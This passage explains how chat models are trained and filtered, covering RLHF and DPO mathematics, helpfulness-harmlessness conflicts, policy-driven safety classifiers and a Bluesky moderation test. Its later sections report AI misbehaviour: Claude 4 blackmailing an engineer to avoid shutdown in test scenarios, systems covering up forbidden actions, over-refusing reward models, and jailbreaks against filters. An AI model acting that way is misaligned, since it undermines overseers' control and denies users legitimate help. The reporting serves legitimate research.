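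If fine-tuning raises a response's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the natural logarithm of the ratio is log 100, or 4.6. The penalty is β times this logarithm. At OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.09, far less than an improvement of 0.8 in the score. At β = 2, the penalty would be 9.2, which would outweigh the improvement.

### What β does to a divided vote

This objective has an exact solution. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, the best possible model satisfies

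*p*\*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), and *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shows how strongly β affects the outcome. Suppose that the model can give only the two responses with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and that it was equally likely to give either one at the start.

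| β | Ratio of first response to second | Share of first response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 | e<sup>40</sup> to 1 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model gives the first response exactly as often as raters are predicted to prefer it. At lower settings, it gives that response almost every time, even if only 69 percent of raters prefer it. Nothing is lost if the other 31 percent were careless, but if they were mostly people who wanted a different kind of answer, such as older users or nurses, the model would almost never give it to them. The reward model can't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same score difference.

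A real training run stops well short of this solution, so the table exaggerates what happened to InstructGPT at β = 0.02. It still shows the right direction of change, and Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the penalty is to keep answers varied. Ouyang and colleagues chose β by trying several values and asking people to rate the results. Values of 0 and 2 both gave poor answers, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

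An answer that starts with a probability of nearly zero usually stays unlikely after that probability is multiplied, so fine-tuning mostly selects among answers the model could already produce. OpenAI described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts. Fine-tuning the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training.

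### The cost to other skills

PPO made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, a side effect that researchers call an alignment tax. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model on GPT-3's original training text during PPO. They added a third term to the objective, γ times the average log-probability of that text, with γ = 27.8. They used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning response. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the model with this addition. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

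| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with counting and arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The repair was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored only 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3.

When the researchers strengthened the KL penalty on the smallest model by raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, the losses in test performance remained and the reward fell sharply. The losses probably remained because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which contain few tasks like those in the tests. The researchers acknowledge that mixing in the old text is also risky, because some of it is abusive or false, and training on it again may preserve behaviour that fine-tuning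 should remove.

### What raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons (±3 points). GPT-3 follows instructions better when given a well-written introduction, and two of the researchers each spent an hour searching for the best one. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers in 71 percent of comparisons (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given this introduction.

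Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. Their ratings measured how useful the answers were, not how much the model knew. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although larger InstructGPT models did better than their GPT-3 counterparts.

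Much of the gain came from training on sample answers alone, but training on rankings added more. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of direct comparisons with a model trained only on sample answers.

In closed tasks, such as summarizing a supplied article, the answer should use only information in the prompt. On these tasks, 41 percent of GPT-3's answers contained made-up facts, compared with 21 percent of InstructGPT's.

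The preference figures barely changed when the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Customers had written most of the original prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Raters who had produced no training data also gave similar verdicts. The figures still call for caution, because all the raters judged answers to prompts that other people had written, without knowing what those people needed.

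The raters' instructions also affected the model's answers. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result because too many factors were involved. The researchers suspect that the model developed this habit of hedging because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, so the reward model learned to score hedged answers highly.

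Languages other than English made up less than 4 percent of the data, yet some of the improvement carried over to them. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 proposed more story topics, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT also wrote the story, but mostly in English. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common it was.

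### Toxicity and bias

The same paper reports much weaker results on harm. The researchers took 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and had each model complete them under three conditions: no special instruction, a request to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and a request for the most biased and offensive language possible. They scored the completions with Perspective, the toxicity filter from Jigsaw. These are the average scores for the largest models, where higher means more toxic.

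| Instruction | GPT-3 | Sample answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction. Human ratings of a smaller set of prompts matched these results. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3.

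In the middle column, the model trained only on sample answers was less toxic than GPT-3 in all three conditions, so the extra toxicity under the offensive instruction came from the later stages. A plausible explanation is that rankings and PPO made the model better at following instructions, including the instruction to be offensive. The model trained only on sample answers was the least toxic, but raters liked it least in this test, possibly because its completions were very short or broken.

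InstructGPT did not score significantly better than GPT-3 on two bias tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Winogender pairs sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. CrowS-Pairs uses similar pairs that differ in the social group they mention. The researchers calculated the entropy, −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, of the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences in a pair. An even split gives 1 bit, the ideal score on this measure, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.72. On Winogender, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, they scored 0.410 and 0.413.

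Asking InstructGPT to be respectful worsened its entropy scores, which fell to 0.696 and 0.243. But entropy measures only how sure a model is, so a model that confidently chose the less stereotyped sentence every time would also score badly. The researchers found no clear pattern in which sentences InstructGPT favoured.

According to OpenAI, both models produced sexual or violent content and abuse of protected groups at equally low rates on ordinary customer prompts. The offensive sentence openings are a deliberately hard test, so they show what a user could get the model to write more than what a typical user saw.

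### Following instructions and avoiding harm

InstructGPT will produce offensive answers because the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. The reward model therefore learned from rankings that put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness.

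"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compares GPT-3's and InstructGPT's answers to a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with more questions of the same sort, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical suggestions. GPT-3's reply was harmless only because it didn't answer the question, and a model that follows instructions loses this accidental protection.

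Ouyang and colleagues postponed training their model to refuse requests, partly because whether a text does harm depends on where it is used. A developer building a toxicity filter, for example, needs toxic examples to train it on. A model trained to refuse might also start refusing innocent requests. The researchers wanted developers to be able to set what a model refuses for each product, but they had no method for that yet.

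When raters rank responses, helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict within a single pair. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete and well-organised answer. Raters should prefer the full answer if they are judging helpfulness, but the refusal if they are judging harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* therefore collects the two rankings separately.

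The chat model still has to give one answer, so someone must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. No comparison between responses can settle what the weight should be. Suppose the full answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores 0 and 1. If the scores count equally, the refusal has the higher total, 1 to −0.5. If harmlessness counts half as much, they tie at 0.5.

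Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Some raters asked the model for help and picked the better response at each turn. Others tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and picked the worse one. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds together worked much better, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportion of each kind in the training data. Chat models trained for both aims remained very helpful and were far harder to provoke than those trained only for helpfulness.

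Bai and colleagues suspected that the way Anthropic gathered its harmlessness data was not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Raters picked the worse response at each turn, so the conversations drifted towards bad behaviour and contained few examples of handling a difficult request well.

More recent work suggests that combining helpfulness and harmlessness has drawbacks. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. In one test, the harmlessness models preferred a refusal in 99 percent of the cases that called for one, but preferred an answer in only 6 percent of the cases that called for an answer. A chat model trained against such scores would serve users very poorly when they asked innocent questions that sound dangerous.

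The mixed models did better on those questions but considerably worse elsewhere. Of the test items that at least one single-purpose model got right, the mixed models got 57 percent right on helpfulness tests and 62 percent on harmlessness tests. This standard is demanding because it compares one model with the combined successes of two. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that many of the same neurons, or internal units, were important for both aims. Copying the activity of these neurons into a mixed model moved its scores in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model. Since Anthropic found that size helps, the losses may be smaller in the much larger models that companies deploy.

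OpenAI has since changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward based on the response rather than on whether the request looks dangerous. Unsafe content lowers the reward in proportion to its severity, and helping the user, directly or indirectly, raises it. A response can therefore earn a good reward by explaining a topic in general terms while leaving out the details that would let someone act on it. OpenAI found GPT-5 safer and more helpful than its earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The two models differ in other ways, but controlled experiments showed differences in the same direction.

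This reduces the conflict for many requests, because refusing and complying are no longer the only options. It does not help a toxicologist who needs the detail that the model omits.

### A shorter route to the same objective

PPO requires several large models in memory at once, and the chat model has to write new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution above and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

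*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) ] + β log *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) would be very expensive to calculate, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the loss for a pair depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same request, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply directly to the chat model:

loss = −log σ( β log [ *p*(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) ] − β log [ *p*(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) ] )

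At the start of training, *p* equals *p*<sub>0</sub>, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

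In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat PPO in summarisation and short dialogues. *CAMEL* (2026) reports a wider shift towards methods like DPO, because PPO takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. DPO needs less computation, but it uses the same kind of comparisons and aims at the same solution, so it treats a divided vote among raters in the same way.

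### Human comparisons in current training

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from human rankings. By 2026, developers had several other sources of reward, including AI models that judge responses, often guided by written rules, and automatic checks for tasks with a verifiable answer. Developers still use human comparisons, but how much they rely on them varies by developer and task.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes a general training system that combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model, one of which generates text as part of its judgement. People also write expert answers that serve as examples of style because, according to the report, a model trained only on machine-written responses tends to become wordy and formulaic. This resembles the first step of InstructGPT, in that raters supply example answers as well as judgements. Other companies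 may train their models differently.

Some recent work uses human comparisons to train the system that grades answers rather than the chat model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) deals with long research reports, which are difficult to grade. General criteria written by people were barely better than chance at predicting which report a reader would prefer. The researchers instead trained a model to write separate criteria for each question. Its reward depended mainly on whether those criteria agreed with human preferences, and less on scores from another language model.

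*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains its reward model partly on 36,255 examples from HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset that includes preferences and written critiques from humans. HelpSteer3's preference labels come from majority votes, so they leave out the minority's view.

Developers also keep using old comparisons. According to Tanwar and Atanasova, the dataset that Anthropic's raters produced for Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper still had over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and developers had used it to train more than 500 public reward models. Bai and colleagues mostly let the raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

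## What changes when the rules are written down?

When Anthropic's raters picked the better of two responses in 2022, they did not record why, so nobody could later look up the rule they had followed. Changing the result meant collecting new comparisons. Developers have since moved much of this work to written policies, which state in ordinary language what is allowed. Language models apply a policy by writing training examples, labelling text or scoring responses, so people do less of the judging.

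Content filters had written rules from the start, but only the raters read them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. If the company changes the policy, it has to retrain the classifier.

### Training data written from a policy

One way to speed this up is to have a language model write the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built this way to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy behind the filters, called a constitution, lists both harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes naming common medications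 and explaining high-school chemistry.

A model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, without any training to refuse, wrote requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless responses to them. To vary these texts, the researchers translated them, paraphrased them and added known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also had a model invent new attacks. They then added harmless conversations from contractors and fine-tuned one language model to check requests and another to check responses.

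The response filter predicts after every token whether the complete response will be harmful. For a response of *T* tokens with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

loss = λ · *L*<sub>next</sub> + Σ<sub>*k*=1…*T*</sub> *L*<sub>class</sub>( *y*, *p*(harmful | first *k* tokens) )

*L*<sub>class</sub> penalises wrong predictions at each point in the response. *L*<sub>next</sub>, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and it keeps the filter from drifting too far from normal language modelling. A product can't take back words the user has already read, so as training went on the researchers gradually replaced each prediction with the highest one so far in the response. If the predictions run 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, the response counts as 0.9 from the second token onward. The product can therefore cut off a response midway, whereas OpenAI's developer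 filter returns its scores only after the last word.

The first version was hard to defeat but far too strict to use. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, for prizes of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the filters refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

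Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of harmless content and reset the thresholds, among other changes. They trained the new version on chemical weapons alone and tested it on 5,681 attacks that used techniques left out of its training. Claude blocked 14 percent of them on its own and over 95 percent with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

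Within that average, Sharma and colleagues report a more noticeable increase in false positives for questions about chemistry, so chemistry students and teachers probably had harmless questions blocked more often than other users did. The protection was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, an attack that works on most questions in a field.

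### Policies supplied at the moment of use

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that developers give a written policy along with each text to check. The model reasons about the policy in writing and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a shopping site could write one about fake reviews. Developers can change a rule just by editing the prompt. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-made policies for products that teenagers use.

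In one test, OpenAI gave the filter several policies at once and counted its answer on a text as correct only if every verdict was right. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version got 46.3 percent of texts right, GPT-5 got 43.2 percent, and the general-purpose model from which OpenAI built the filter got 32.5 percent. These scores look low partly because the test is strict. With five policies and independent errors, for instance, a filter that was 86 percent accurate on each policy would score only 47 percent.

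On the test set that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, the filter's F1 score was 82.9 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5's 79.8. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than one that works directly from the policy. They are also faster and cheaper to run, so they may still be the better choice for a company with plenty of labels and a stable policy.

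*Shieldstral* (July 2026) describes a much smaller filter, with 3 billion parameters, that turns each policy into yes-or-no questions such as "Does this content promote violence?" Let *z*<sub>yes</sub> and *z*<sub>no</sub> be the model's raw scores for the tokens "yes" and "no". The filter then computes

*s* = exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / ( exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub>) )

and flags the text if *s* is above 0.5. This equals σ(*z*<sub>yes</sub> − *z*<sub>no</sub>), the same function that a reward model uses to compare two responses.

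A filter of this kind could learn to answer "yes" to anything unpleasant, whatever the question. To prevent this, the developers paired the same text with different questions. A violent text might appear once with a question about violence, labelled "yes", and once with a question about a related harm that it does not contain, labelled "no". Adding 4.4 million such machine-written examples raised the filter's F1 score on unfamiliar categories from 61.1 to 84.4. After further changes, it scored 91.3 on a separate test with 52 narrow categories defined independently of the training data. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1, but it has 20 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

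Language models wrote and checked the texts in that test, and the developers balanced the numbers of matching and non-matching texts. On a real platform, nearly everything people post is acceptable.

### A test on Bluesky posts

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested filters on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, only 2.7 percent broke the rules.

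The researchers tested one safety model with fixed categories, Llama Guard 4, and one that accepts any policy, Shieldstral. They compared both with the general-purpose models they were built from. These are the results on the random sample.

| Model | Policy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
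| Llama 4 (base of Llama Guard) | Bluesky's | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral (base of Shieldstral) | Bluesky's | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Bluesky's | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | Bluesky's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Giving Llama Guard the Bluesky policy helped, but it still missed half the violations. Shieldstral missed very few, but it flagged 34 percent of all posts, and more than nine in ten of those flags were wrong. Both did worse than the general models they came from, so the extra safety training seems to have made them less able to apply another organisation's rules.

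This small test covered two filters, and its random sample contained only about 27 violations, so one post changes recall by almost four percentage points. Raising the threshold on Shieldstral's output score would probably remove some false positives but miss more violations. The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which handles only text. Even so, an F1 score of 91.3 on synthetic texts does not guarantee useful performance on a real platform.

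With only short definitions of each category, the general-purpose models flagged far too many posts. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 scores by up to 25 percent.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared rules with examples by giving the models some of Bluesky's past decisions in place of the detailed policy. Gemini 3.5, the best model, was about as accurate with examples (an F1 score of 0.59) as with rules (0.60), but labelling with examples cost about three times as much. Written rules would also be much easier to revise.

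### Feedback from a model that reads the rules

Developers began to use written rules in fine-tuning at about the same time. Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI in December 2022. It replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. It works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests that people designed to provoke harmful responses.
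2. A prompt gives the model a principle from the written list, asks it to criticise its own answer and then asks for a better one. This can happen several times, with different principles.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The resulting model writes two responses to each request. A second model reads both, along with a principle, and gives a probability that each is the better one.
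5. These AI comparisons and the human ones on helpfulness train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in InstructGPT.

The reward model learns from a probability instead of a single winner. If the second model gives response A an 80 percent chance of being better, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log 4, or 1.39, because σ(1.39) = 0.8. The probability measures only one model's uncertainty, not how many people would prefer response B.

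OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, break the policy into simple statements about a response, such as "it apologises" or "it lectures the user". A language model judges whether each statement is true, and the training system adds a weighted sum of these judgements to the usual reward:

*r*<sub>total</sub> = *r*<sub>helpful</sub> + Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> · *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the grader's probability that statement *i* is true, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. Suppose a refusal with a lecture scores 1.0 for helpfulness and a plainer refusal scores 0.8. If lecturing has a weight of −0.5, their totals are 0.5 and 0.8, so training favours the plainer one. A company that later wants warmer refusals can add a statement about warmth without asking raters to compare thousands of refusals again.

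### Teaching the policy to the chat model

With rule-based rewards, only the grader has to read the rules. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the rules to the chat model itself. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains, the training system adds the relevant part of the policy to a request and tells a model to consult it before answering. The system records the model's reasoning and answer, and a judge model that also has the policy discards unsafe answers. The training example contains the original request, without the policy, followed by the reasoning and the answer. The chat model thus learns to recall and apply the rules when they are not in the prompt.

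In o3's training, the policy was used mainly to decide whether to comply or refuse, and the decision depended heavily on how a request sounded. OpenAI asked o3 for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when OpenAI asked for the same information slightly more bluntly.

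OpenAI's answer was safe-completions, the response-based training that the company used for GPT-5. The method keeps the example-writing stage of deliberative alignment but gives the model three options: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores helpfulness, *h*, and another scores safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

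*r* = *h* · *s*

The scores below are invented to show the effect.

| Response to a risky request | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation and where to get help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

If the two scores were added, a high helpfulness score could make up for a serious violation. Multiplying them prevents this, since a safety score of 0 always gives a reward of 0. Borderline cases still depend on the grader. If the second response had a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.63, higher than the general explanation's.

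GPT-5 declined to provide specifications when OpenAI gave it the engineering version of the pyrotechnics request. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data sheets and offered a circuit template without numbers.

OpenAI rewrote the policy as well. The older version required the model to refuse requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and requests that too closely resembled them. The new test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so GPT-5 may give a broad overview of common car theft methods. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model must refuse even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

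In controlled experiments, OpenAI compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and four responses to each. The model trained with safe-completions was safer on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe as the other model on clearly harmless or clearly malicious ones. In this comparison, another language model graded the responses and sorted the prompts by intent. Its labels erred on the side of caution, with some ambiguous prompts labelled as malicious.

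### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

A policy can't describe every situation, so its value in training depends on whether the model applies the policy's principles to situations it doesn't describe. Anthropic saw a clear failure to generalise in 2025, when Claude 4, working as an agent with access to a company's email in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary chat, and good behaviour there had not carried over to work with tools.

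The researchers first tried training on examples very close to the test. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passed up the chance to misbehave. The average misconduct rate across three kinds of scenario fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

Three million tokens of a very different kind of example did as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, with a rate of around 1 percent. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, with no tools and no threat to Claude itself. The result depended on the written constitution, because Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant passage. Without that revision, the rate was 19 percent.

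The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not involve blackmail, but in one experiment training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Explanations may produce these results by ruling out some of the lessons that a model could draw from its examples. A model trained on an example of declining to recommend a drug dose might learn to protect people from dangerous mistakes or to avoid medicine altogether, since the example fits both. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which written specification they had been trained on beforehand.

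Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a much less optimistic account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

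The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found poor generalisation when they trained on test-like examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Their better methods also did well on a broader audit, though they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out failures outside the limited set they cover. Lindsey describes what usually happens across a company's training, where not every change comes with carefully revised explanations.

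Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some further evidence that improvements can spread. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents design training to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark kept out of the training, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, while Lindsey's concern extends to behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

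These findings are only indirectly relevant to people who use chat products. A model that refrains from blackmail in a fictional office may still handle a patient's question worse in Bengali than in English, and blackmail tests don't measure that difference.

### Who writes the rules, and who interprets them?

Written rules seem fairer than a pool of ratings because people outside the company can read them and object. For example, an organisation for older people could notice that OpenAI's definition of hate leaves out age and ask the company to add it. Nobody could find such an omission in thousands of unexplained preferences. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) likewise sets out the values that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and the company uses it directly in training.

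But publishing a policy does not give its readers a say in it. The constitution's named authors are five people and "several Claude models", and the acknowledgements list Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. A handful of authors can write a policy for millions of users, whereas a company that uses ratings at least needs the judgement of dozens of raters. Some companies have asked the public to contribute, which a later section covers.

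Someone also has to interpret the text. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, compare Anthropic's 20,000-word document with constitutional law, where people argue about how closely to follow the wording. For a chat model, much of the interpretation happens in training. OpenAI developed the approach behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgements about how policies apply. A developer can't see those judgements by reading the policy, though they influence the model's verdicts as much as the wording does.

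The Bluesky study shows how much two interpretations of one policy can differ. One model labeled a crude insult aimed at Christ and the reader "intolerance" because of its religious target, while another labeled it "rude" because of its language. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second tended to cite the exceptions. Two of the researchers, using the same policy and posts, independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

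A filter's explanation of its verdict may not make such disputes easier to settle, because the explanation can be wrong. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard may contain invented content, including statements that do not reflect the policy it was given. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning could therefore be a less complete guide to how newer models reach their decisions.

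Companies also keep some of their rules private. Bluesky publishes its general guidelines but not the detailed instructions for its human moderators, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use rules from Hive, the outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels. People can dispute a published principle, but the decision about their post may depend on a rule they have never seen.

A company can respond to disputes by adding rules and exceptions, and the Bluesky results suggest that this often improves a model's decisions. It also makes the policy harder for ordinary people to read and challenge. Meta's content policy is more than 26,000 words long, and Bluesky's is about a ninth of that. When two of the models had to justify their decisions on 1,000 moderated posts, each cited about half of Bluesky's 177 rules. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of the posts, but a user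 could not tell which ones the models had overlooked.

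## What happens when a filter is placed around a trained model?

In a current chat product, an input filter, the model or an output filter can stop a risky request. Afterwards, the company can search stored conversations for patterns of misuse that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this combination "defense in depth", because no layer is reliable on its own.

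The trained model makes most everyday judgements, since it can weigh the context, explain a refusal and offer part of what the user wanted. Anthropic uses its strictest filters in areas where one bad answer could do great damage. On Claude Fable, its most capable public line of models, these filters cover offensive hacking, much of advanced biology and some work on building AI models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore set off a filter without typing anything suspicious.

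A flag can have very different consequences, and so can a mistaken flag.

| Action after a flag | What the user loses if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|
| Warning | A little time |
| Fallback to a less capable model | Some quality |
| Rewriting of the response | Possibly an important detail |
| Block | The answer |
| Human review | Some privacy |
| Suspension of the account | All use of the product |

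A company can tolerate more false positives when the action is mild, so it can set a lower threshold for a fallback than for a suspension.

In Claude's apps, a fallback sends the flagged request to one of Anthropic's Opus models. The app displays a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the filter again. Users can also turn fallback off, so that a flag pauses the conversation and lets them edit their message. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request gets no answer.

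A company must keep data to review it later. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It logs every time a person views the data.

### Before the model, after it, or both

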